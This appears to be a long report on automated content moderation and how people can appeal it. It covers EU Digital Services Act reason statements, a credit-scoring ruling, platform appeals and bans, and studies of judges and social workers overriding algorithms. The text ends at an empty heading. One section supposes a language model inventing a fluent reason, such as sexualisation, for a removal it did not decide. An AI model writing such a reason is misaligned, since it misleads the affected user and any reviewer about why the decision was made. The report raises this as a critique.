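> We removed your video of 4 March throughout the EU, with no end date. Nobody reported it. Our software matched it to a video we removed on 2 March under our rule against racist abuse. That rule lets people share such footage to condemn it, but the software compared only the footage, not your caption. No person has reviewed your post. If your caption condemns the abuse, you can tell us in a complaint within six months. You can also go to an out-of-court dispute body or a court.

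With the boilerplate notice, she can't tell whether the platform objects to the abuse, to her filming a stranger without his consent, or to a song playing on the bus. She can only deny breaking a rule, or guess at the objection and perhaps answer the wrong one. The person who reads her complaint can't tell from it where to look, and may see racist abuse in the video and uphold the removal.

The usable notice lets her argue that the exception applies. She can quote her caption, translate it if necessary, and point out that the software never checked it. The reviewer then has one clear question to answer, probably by reading a sentence.

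This notice also shows that nobody has checked whether the exception to the platform's rule applies. Software could fill in every detail of the notice from its own records, but the employee who drafted the template would have had to realize that the software removes posts without applying the whole rule. Writing reasons can therefore test the design of a system, even when no person writes the individual notice.

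### How specific are real statements?

Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements that large platforms submitted to the DSA's public database over ten days in November 2023. About 99.8% cited the platform's own terms rather than the law.

The database has a compulsory field for the facts behind each decision, but most platforms filled it with templates. Google Shopping used a single standard text in 99.5% of its statements. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only that the decision followed an investigation on the company's own initiative, which doesn't explain what was wrong with a particular video. Facebook and Instagram used just two sentences, one for content and one for accounts. The one for content was "This content was determined to violate terms of use".

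AliExpress did better. For example, it told one seller that a product's brand name was wrong, which the seller could either correct or dispute.

More recent evidence is limited but consistent with this. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, using a language model to grade them and then checking the grades. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, and on a stricter reading the number rose to 24. The one statement that gave an explanation on both readings concerned the removal of a browser extension that requested two named permissions it didn't use. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. The sample is small and 23 of the statements came from a single day, so it can't show how common such entries are among the more than 4.7 billion in the database.

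The public entries also differ from the notices that users receive. They leave out personal data, and the database has no field for available remedies, which Article 17 requires platforms to explain to users. Some users may get a better explanation than the public record suggests, so the research is stronger evidence about what outsiders can check than about what users are told.

Some of the vagueness comes from the database's own categories. Ranucci and colleagues examined the 17 that it offers for classifying a decision. One is a catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms. Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. A platform can therefore often choose either a specific category or the catch-all, and both would be accurate. Some ordinary rules, such as a requirement that sellers verify their identity, have no suitable category.

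They support this with an experiment in which a language model sorted platforms' terms into the 17 categories and chose the catch-all most often. That result is weak, because a human annotator agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all choices. The 99.8% figure is the share of statements based on platforms' own terms, but they treat it as the share that use the catch-all. A statement can cite a platform's own terms and still be quite specific.

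Some statements arrive late or seem to be missing. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the second half of 2025, X's statements reached the database a median of 30.9 days after the decision. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the database held only about 170,000 matching statements. The two sources may count actions differently, but outside reviewers can't check missing statements for mistakes.

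In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) used 3.52 billion statements to test what the database could reveal about moderation. They concluded that the database lacks key data for scrutinising decisions, and that its design would prevent it from meeting its objectives even if platforms reported perfectly.

### Explaining a credit score

The right to an explanation of an automated decision comes from data protection law, and a dispute over a phone contract has clarified what that right requires. A mobile operator in Austria turned down a customer after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". She then had trouble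 getting that ruling enforced, and a court in Vienna asked the EU's highest court what such information has to include.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as the data protection blog datenschutz notizen reports. A general description of credit scoring would therefore not be enough, nor would a complex formula that the customer can't understand. The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

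Suppose the agency tells the applicant that an unpaid bill of €80 lowered her score and that she would have passed without it. If she has a receipt, she can prove that she paid. That puts her in a better position than OQ, who received her SCHUFA score with only a broad description of the method. But the explanation does not show why someone with that score can't be trusted with €10 a month. The phone company would have to supply that reason, because it chose to rely on the score.

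Dun & Bradstreet could still have a legitimate interest in keeping parts of its method secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the judgment requires a company that believes the information contains a trade secret to tell an authority or court instead of simply withholding it. The authority or court then balances the interests.

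### Does having to justify a decision improve it?

The best recent test comes from a US university course, where Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students write a short proposal for a data analysis and gave each of them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references.

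The researchers randomly assigned some students to accept or reject each suggestion, and others to also write a brief justification for each decision. The main comparison included 129 students.

| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and justification (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

Requiring justifications made students better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, rather than just more likely to reject any suggestion. They rejected many more of the flawed suggestions and accepted slightly more of the sound ones, though the second change was not statistically significant. The average student made about 3.4 mistakes in eight decisions without the requirement and 2.2 with it, counting both accepted flawed suggestions and rejected sound ones as mistakes.

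Students who had to justify their decisions still accepted two in five flawed suggestions, often with thin comments such as "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable". Some correctly rejected every flawed suggestion but wrote only "Not really necessary" each time, so a later reviewer couldn't tell whether they had noticed the flaws. Requiring people to write a reason can apparently improve their decisions even when the reasons they write are poor.

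The students were revising their own work and half of the suggestions were flawed, whereas a benefits reviewer judges strangers and may see a mistake only once in a hundred cases. The experiment also required reasons for both accepting and rejecting a suggestion, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends as a safeguard against rubber-stamping. It is therefore no evidence for a one-sided rule like Telangana's.

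Older experiments tested accountability more generally, with mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in which relying on automated cues could lead them to miss a problem or act on a wrong cue. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

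*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a more encouraging experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80%, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. These results fit the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that over-reliance on automation appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Tao and colleagues' result is a good reason to try written justifications in a benefits office, but we can't use it to predict how large the effect would be there.

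### The cost of writing reasons

Writing reasons takes time. Among the students who didn't accept all eight suggestions, the median time to finish the set was about two minutes without justifications and five minutes with them. That is roughly 22 extra seconds per decision, more than the 18 seconds the benefits reviewer spends on an entire case when she clears 200 an hour.

Suppose an agency spends an extra 22 seconds on each of 1,000 decisions, or about six hours in total. If half of the software's recommendations are wrong and the effect is as large as in the experiment, reviewers accept 120 fewer wrong recommendations, which takes about three minutes of extra work for each mistake avoided. If only 1% are wrong, they accept 2.4 fewer, and each mistake avoided takes about two and a half hours. That is a small amount of time to prevent a mistake that would deprive a family of a year's benefits,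 but far too much to prevent one that would hide an advertisement for sunglasses.

This calculation covers only the effect on the decision-maker. Once someone has designed the template, software can fill in a specific notice from its records with almost no extra effort, and the notice still helps the user and any later reviewer.

### Helping people to break the rules

A detailed notice might also teach people how to avoid detection. A spammer who learns that a filter reacts to a certain phrase can change the phrase and try again. Article 17 partly deals with this by exempting deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. The exemption is important because so much of what platforms remove is spam.

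For other content, it helps to separate the rule from the method of detection. The developer of the browser extension needed to know which two permissions caused the problem, but not how the store had found them. Removing those permissions would mean complying with the rule. The usable notice about the bus video reveals that the software compares footage and ignores captions, which might encourage someone to crop a banned clip before posting it again. But anyone whose copies keep disappearing could probably work that out, and the woman can't explain what the software missed unless she knows that it didn't read her caption.

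### Reasons from a model that did not decide

A language model can now write a fluent, specific reason for almost any decision, including one it had no part in. Suppose a classifier removes the breast cancer post because of its nudity score, and the platform has a language model write the notice. The model might write that the photographs were sexualised and had no clear medical purpose. The user could then spend her appeal refuting a claim that did not affect the decision.

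The courts' objection to new reasons composed afterwards also applies when a model writes the notice, even if it does so only a second after the removal. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) makes the general point that a retrievable statement of reasoning is not "retrievable reasoning". Generated text also removes most of the benefit Tao and colleagues found, because a reviewer who only has to approve a justification can do so as thoughtlessly as she approved the original refusal.

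Reading the text more carefully may not expose the problem. Brandes took an accurate record of an invented decision, changed a dissenting vote to agreement and described the result as unanimous. The false record passed every automatic check and read well. Only comparing it with a log the decision-maker hadn't written would have exposed it.

Researchers have also used language models to link platforms' vague statements to the relevant clauses in their terms. This can help a user find the rule that probably applies, provided the platform doesn't present the model's guess as its own reason for the decision.

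An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If a platform says it removed the bus video because the caption didn't condemn the abuse, the auditor can submit the same footage with a caption that clearly condemns it. If the software removes that copy too, the missing condemnation did not cause the original removal.

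## What happens when someone appeals a removed post or a banned account?

The woman in Athens has at least six months to complain about the removal of her bus video. Article 20 of the DSA requires all but the smallest online platforms to run a free electronic complaint system for people who have lost a post, an account, advertising income or visibility. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

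If a complaint gives good enough grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must explain the outcome and tell the user that they can take the dispute to an outside body. It must not decide complaints solely by automated means. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions, but the law doesn't specify how closely. A company could have software draft every answer and an employee approve them in batches, which raises the same problem of token reviewers as Article 22 of the GDPR.

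Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This figure is a count rather than a rate, and it would rise if platforms either made more mistakes or became better at finding them.

### An appeal with no room for an argument

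The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) also reports a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the appeal process did not appear to let people add an explanation or supporting evidence. Ireland's media regulator had forwarded 97 complaints for the investigation.

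With an appeal form like that, the Athens woman can only press a button, so she can't explain that her caption condemns the abuse. The review starts with the same footage and label as before. If software that ignores captions does the review, it will probably reach the same decision.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users who appeal will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files (The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026)). The files could especially help people who have lost an account. The Commission had criticised Meta for giving users no way to attach a document proving that a Facebook page was theirs (Ströbele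 Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026)).

The agreement spares Meta a possible fine, but the Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what role automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Her requests are sensible because reviewers will get more facts from a text box, but no more time to read them or authority to act on them.

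### Losing a whole account

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the case from a *New York Times* investigation.

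The sentence was true only of Meta's own process, since users in the EU can still go to an outside body or a court. The refusal also breached Article 20 if no qualified employee had supervised it, but users can't easily find that out.

Other users never got a proper appeal. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, lost two Instagram accounts because Meta had banned the Facebook account linked to them. He told Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, that the email gave no specific reason. When he followed the link to object, he got a message that Meta was checking his documents, although he hadn't submitted any. Ann Austin, who founded the Hamburg arts platform PRAZZLE Arts, paid for two Meta subscriptions that promise access to human support, only to be able to reach a person. She reached someone once, but that person couldn't help her. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it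 gives reasons as the DSA requires, but it didn't answer when she asked whether a human is guaranteed to oversee an appeal.

Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child sexual exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *Times* intervened. In ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, a California user says Meta refused an appeal in less than a minute. Meta restored the account after the station asked about it. The Baltimore station WMAR-2 News reports that two women got their accounts back after it contacted the company.

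We can't tell from these stories how common wrongful bans are, because people go to a reporter when their appeal fails. Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would take over more of this work, but it told the *Times* that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper raised. The stories do show that Meta could reject an appeal and then reverse the ban after a journalist asked about the account. Fear of bad publicity may explain some of these reversals. It's a less convincing explanation for Rodney's, since an ordinary appeal should have been able to establish that hackers had taken over the account.

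Even a quick reversal can come too late. On 17 October 2026, the day of nationwide "No Kings" protests against President Trump, Meta disabled the organisers' Instagram account for several hours. Ballweber (2026) reports in *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte* that Meta said its AI system had flagged the account as a possible bot because of unusually high activity. The protests probably caused that activity. Meta apologised, but the organisers did not accept the explanation and accused the company of censorship.

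### Taking the dispute outside

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, without complaining to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform bears most of the cost even if it wins. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but the decision does not bind either side, and the user can still go to court.

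One such body is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which started with a grant from the Meta-financed trust that funds the Oversight Board. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its experts check whether the platform applied its own policies correctly, including any exceptions. They could recognise that the bus video qualifies for the exception for condemning abuse, but if the policy had no such exception, they would have little basis for restoring the video.

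The Centre first checks that a dispute falls within its scope, then asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour without anyone examining the case.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions. After review, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 were default decisions. Decisions took 65 days on average.

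The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Counting default decisions as wins would raise users' success rate to 88%, but that figure would mostly measure how often platforms sent the Centre nothing.

| What the user wanted | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account restored | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
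| A removed post restored | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Someone else's post removed | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

The default figure for accounts is an estimate, calculated as the total minus the other two rows. By that estimate, about 97% of account decisions were defaults, compared with about a third of decisions about posts that had stayed up. This is partly because the Centre can follow a link to a post that is still online, but only the platform can retrieve one it has removed. People who have lost a post or an account therefore depend more on the platform's cooperation.

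In disputes about accounts, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes can't find the post, and sometimes send something of little use, such as the short description on a user's profile. Thomas Hughes, who runs the Centre, told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations" (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*).

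The largest group of these bans was for breaking rules about accounts rather than content, so in some cases there may have been no offending post to send. The No Kings account, for instance, attracted attention because of how active it was. But a platform that bans someone for their behaviour should have a record of that behaviour, and it could send the record.

Platforms also have little to lose by not sending the disputed content. A default decision contains no finding that the platform broke its own rules, and the platform can ignore it. If the platform sends the content, it may receive a reasoned decision against it. Users have told the Centre they are frustrated when they win by default but still don't get a proper review.

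Users facing the most serious accusations may not get even a default decision. The Centre does not take disputes about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright. Rodney's case involved the first two, so she could not have used the Centre even if she had lived in the EU. Another certified body might accept such a case, and users can still go to court, but a court case takes far more time and money.

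### Results by platform

The results for posts differ by platform, and the percentages below cover only cases in which the Centre reviewed the content.

| Platform | Eligible disputes of all kinds | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave a post up overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5,194 | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) |
| Instagram | 4,955 | 78 of 167 (47%) | 547 of 770 (71%) |
| TikTok | 1,738 | 41 of 83 (49%) | 353 of 564 (63%) |
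| YouTube | 488 | Not reported | 121 of 227 (53%) |

YouTube began sending content only after October 2025, and it maintains that comments fall outside the DSA altogether.

Platforms do not always act on decisions against them. Facebook restored a Czech photographer's nude picture, with both nipples blurred, about three months after the photographer complained. TikTok restored the post of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech, but left up a video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The Centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from three civil society organisations, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

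Those disputes all concerned posts that platforms had left up, so the record on restoring removed posts may be better. The Centre doesn't know, because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, examined 2025 data from several certified bodies and likewise concluded that platforms' participation and information sharing limit how well the system works. Two of them work for User Rights, a certified body, so they have an interest in stronger duties for platforms, but the Centre's own figures also support their conclusion.

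### Why half of appeals can succeed when few decisions are wrong

The Centre's overturn rates depend on who appeals, as do the success rates of platforms' own appeals. Two platforms with very different error rates can have the same overturn rate. Suppose each removes a million posts, and one is wrong 5% of the time and the other 20%.

Suppose two platforms each remove one million posts, all from different users. The more accurate platform makes 50,000 wrongful removals. If one in 1,000 of those users goes to an outside body, along with one in 19,000 of the 950,000 whose posts broke the rules, that body receives 50 good cases and 50 bad ones. The less accurate platform makes 200,000 wrongful removals, but its users know less about their rights, so only one in 4,000 of those wrongly removed posts is disputed. If one in 16,000 of the other 800,000 is also disputed, there are again 50 good cases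 and 50 bad ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn half of the disputed removals from each platform, although one makes four times as many mistakes as the other.

Who brings the disputes also has a large effect on the Centre's real figures. Its three civil society organisations account for roughly half of the reviewed cases about posts left online. They look for hate speech and choose what to submit, and the Centre overturned the platform in 68% of their cases. Without them, the overall overturn rate for such posts would be just under 60% instead of 63%. The rate was 84% for digiQ, a Slovak group, and 64% for the Polish association "NEVER AGAIN". This could mean that platforms moderate Slovak worse than Polish, or that digiQ picks clearer examples.

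Account disputes are filtered further, because the Centre can review only those for which the platform sends the content. If platforms find it easier to produce a post when the violation is obvious, the reviewed cases will tend to be ones where the platform was right. The 35% overturn rate is therefore poor evidence that about two-thirds of all bans are justified.

The figures are more useful as a guide to where to look for mistakes. In disputes about restricted goods and services, the Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of 19 decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave a post up. This suggests platforms may be too strict about restricted goods and services and too lenient about hate speech. Regulators could test this on random samples, which would also include the many mistakes that nobody appeals.

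### The Oversight Board's first account case

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to review a decision about a post. The Board accepts only a small fraction of these requests, and Meta has committed to following the Board's rulings on individual posts. Users cannot ask the Board to review a ban. Its first decision on a ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), came from a case that Meta referred.

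In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third directed a sexual insult at her. Meta also referred two posts unrelated to her. One used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and the other called for the deportation of a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport.

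Meta acted on the posts about the journalist only because she knew people who worked there. After her first complaint, it removed the insult and gave the account a strike, a recorded violation that counts toward a penalty. After her second, it identified the two threats and disabled the account, along with others linked to the same man. The journalist said that he had also stalked her offline and that his posts had set off many threats from other people.

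The Board agreed with the ban and with the removal of all five posts. It thought the bullseye images were credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouraged others to do so. The images contributed nothing to public debate that might have justified keeping them. The man had also ignored numerous strikes and warnings, so the Board thought no milder penalty would have protected her.

It was much less satisfied with how Meta had reached that outcome. Meta had left the threats up for a long time, and someone without the journalist's contacts would have had no recourse. The delay was also unfair to the account holder, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

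### No step between a strike and a ban

Meta can permanently ban an account in two ways. Under its strike system, penalties grow as violations accumulate, and Meta automatically disables an account that passes a threshold. For what it calls egregious violations, such as a credible threat to someone's life, Meta can disable an account immediately. This account was close to the strike threshold but had not reached it when Meta used the immediate process.

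On Facebook, users with many strikes can lose the ability to post for up to 30 days at a time. Meta told the Board that it doesn't suspend posting on Instagram and only blocks accounts from broadcasting live. It had restricted this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the user made his threats in ordinary posts, which these restrictions would not have stopped. Live restrictions also have no effect on the many users who never broadcast live, or on those with 1,000 followers or fewer, who can't.

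The Board suggested making such an account read-only for a fixed time. It also wanted Meta to be able to impose a long but temporary suspension for egregious violations with mitigating circumstances. Without these options, a reviewer who thinks that banning the account would be too harsh and banning it from live video too weak cannot act on that judgement.

By contrast, the Board thought reviewers had too much discretion over egregious violations. Meta looks at factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board considered so broad that two reviewers could reach very different results. It also worried that overly detailed instructions could lead reviewers to miss a threat that takes an unfamiliar form. It proposed a more detailed framework that still leaves room for context. Meta's public explanations were also inconsistent, with one page putting a 30-day restriction on creating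 content at five strikes and another at ten.

### What 750 people told the Board

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Most came from people who had lost accounts and did not understand the reason or believed it was wrong. Many said they had been banned for child sexual exploitation although they had never posted anything like it. Others said they could not appeal, or that their appeal was refused within moments. The commenters were not a random sample, and the Board did not investigate each story, but it noted that the comments matched the complaints it had received since 2020.

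The case Meta chose to refer was very different from most of theirs, because it concerned a man who had posted clear threats and the Board received no statement from him. It was therefore a good test of whether Meta may ban someone for a grave violation, but it showed little about whether Meta can tell when it has banned the wrong person.

The Oversight Board did address that problem in five principles for Meta and other platforms:

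- *Rules.* Platforms should publish clear rules on bans, including the thresholds for each penalty and the violations that lead to an immediate ban.
- *Reasons.* Users should learn which rule they broke, whether automation or a government request played a part, and how to appeal. They should still be able to see this after losing the account.
- *Threats.* Companies should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, and give journalists and others at high risk a dedicated way to reach them.
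- *Appeals.* Users should be able to explain in writing why the decision is wrong, and human review should have priority in borderline cases.
- *Statistics.* Platforms should report how many accounts they ban under each system, how many bans follow a government request, and how the figures vary by region and language.

The Board criticised companies that handle appeals by running the case through the same automated process again, "expecting different results with the same inputs".

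Meta answered all the Board's questions during the case. Because this was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, but it expects to make them in later account cases. Meta did not respond when WMAR-2 News sought comment for a report on the Board's call for more transparency. The text box that Meta has since promised fits the principle on appeals, but it resulted from the Commission's case and is for users in the EU.

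### When winning an appeal fixes only one post

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later Meta removed it automatically because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to one of the company's matching banks, the lists its software uses to find copies of forbidden material.

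Other users had posted the same cartoon and had it removed in the same way. The Oversight Board reported in its 2022 decision on the case that 215 users had appealed and 98% of them had won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case, so its software could go on removing copies that its reviewers kept restoring.

The reviewers had correctly decided nearly every appeal, but each decision restored one post and left the bank unchanged. The Board recommended that Meta automatically reassess any image in a bank if users often appeal its removal and often win. A simple rule could have caught this image, because even ten successful appeals in a row should be very unlikely if an image breaks the rules and reviewers decide correctly.

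Accounts restored on appeal can be banned again. One user told ABC7 Chicago (*Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*) that Meta disabled her page again after her appeal succeeded, and she had to win a second time. Amy Friend, who sells quilting patterns through Instagram, told Boston 25 News (*Back in Business*) that Meta had locked her out twice. Reporters don't know what triggered the later bans, but if the original cause is still in the system, restoring the account doesn't prevent another ban.

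In 2026, users of the chat platform Discord reported losing their accounts after posting images such as chessboards, game textures and Minecraft screenshots. In July, Discord co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy apologised for wrongly banning about 200 users over grid-like images and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images, according to GMX.

*Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, donn's post on the forum Tildes, reproduces Discord's statement on X explaining the bans. Discord said its software compares uploads with known harmful material. After a match, the system should have paused the user's uploads until an employee had checked the image, but a bug banned the account instead. Employees then looked at the images and cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the bans from being lifted.

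These reviewers had the facts, had the authority under Discord's procedures to clear the account, and reached the right decision. An audit of their decisions would have found nothing wrong, yet users banned in May stayed banned for more than a month. Discord could have found the fault much earlier by checking whether cleared users could log in. The company says it has now reinstated everyone affected.

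Once someone had noticed the mistakes, fixing them was fairly simple. Meta had to take the cartoon out of the bank, and Discord had to fix a bug. The bus video would be harder. The platform was right to remove the copy that the stranger's friends posted to celebrate the abuse. If it deletes the clip from its bank after the Athens woman wins her appeal, the friends' next upload will get through. If it leaves the clip there, the next person who shares it to condemn the abuse will lose their post too. The platform could keep the clip in the bank but have the software send any matching video and its caption to a reviewer before removing anything.

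## Do professionals who override an algorithm decide better than it does?

Sending the bus video to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer decides better than the software would. The best evidence comes from courts and child protection agencies, where two strong studies seem to conflict. In one American city, most bail judges made worse decisions when they departed from an algorithm's advice. In a Colorado county, social workers protected children better with a risk score they were free to ignore than without one.

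Both results can be true because the studies make different comparisons. The first compares judges who have an algorithm with the algorithm alone. The second compares workers who have a score with workers who don't, and only estimates what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone.

### Bail judges and a risk score

After an arrest, an American bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where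 the algorithm recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

The law gives these judges one narrow goal, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, meaning few missed court dates and few arrests for new crimes. Judges may not use bail to punish anyone, so a good decision has a single agreed measure.

A strict judge will often see less misconduct because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm would match it on this measure, even if she is stricter than its designers.

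### Outcomes that nobody sees

Judges are hard to compare with the algorithm because it would have released some defendants whom the judges detained, and there is no record of what those defendants would have done if released. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all the detained defendants would have behaved well or all of them badly.

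The solution relies on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose the algorithm would release everyone in a certain low-scoring group. One judge releases 80% of the group, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. Extending that trend to 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group, including the people these judges kept in jail. The researchers did this with all 62 judges and repeated it for different cut-off scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

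The method is accurate only if the extended line is, but the line usually didn't have to go far, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. In one check, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Most judges did worse

Angelova and colleagues' main estimate, which is the same in the journal version, is that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the uncertainty range is wide, from about 42% to 97%.

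Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. The number of cases would still have risen. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom 132 committed misconduct, while releasing all 1,000 would have led to about 147 cases.

On those figures, only 15 of the 170 people in jail, about 9%, would have committed misconduct, so the judges detained people who were safer on average than those they released. The 9% is very rough, because it could be as low as 3% or as high as 15% if the 14.7% is off by one percentage point.

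### What the better judges do differently

A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges aren't just luck. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and legal training did not predict who would do well, but judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

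That group includes every judge with more than a 10% estimated chance of beating the algorithm, because the data on individual judges were too noisy to divide them more precisely. As a group, these judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the others increased it by 3.5 points.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used, such as prior arrests, in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference therefore seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have.

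Some of that information was in the report. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact helped much in predicting risk. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a witness, which predicted misconduct. They also required money for release more often, although the report had no information on what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often attached other conditions, such as drug treatment or supervision.

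In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on demographics, especially race. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be racially fairer than it. The researchers measured racial fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct.

Weaker judges also let unrelated cases affect their decisions. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not measurably change.

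### Child protection teams and a score they could ignore

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial in a Colorado child protection agency. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator. They have only minutes to consider the allegation and the family's history, and they send an investigator for about 30% of reports.

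The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. For a random half of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. The score predicted how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. It came with no recommendation, and teams did not have to use it, but judging by their notes, they looked at it in at least 73% of cases. For the other households, the screen showed no score. A family that came back during the trial stayed in its original group.

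Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state, which are a better measure of success than the agency's own records because the agency decides what goes into those. They combined six kinds of visit that doctors associate with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. That drop narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068), but all six kinds of visit fell.

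### How the score helped

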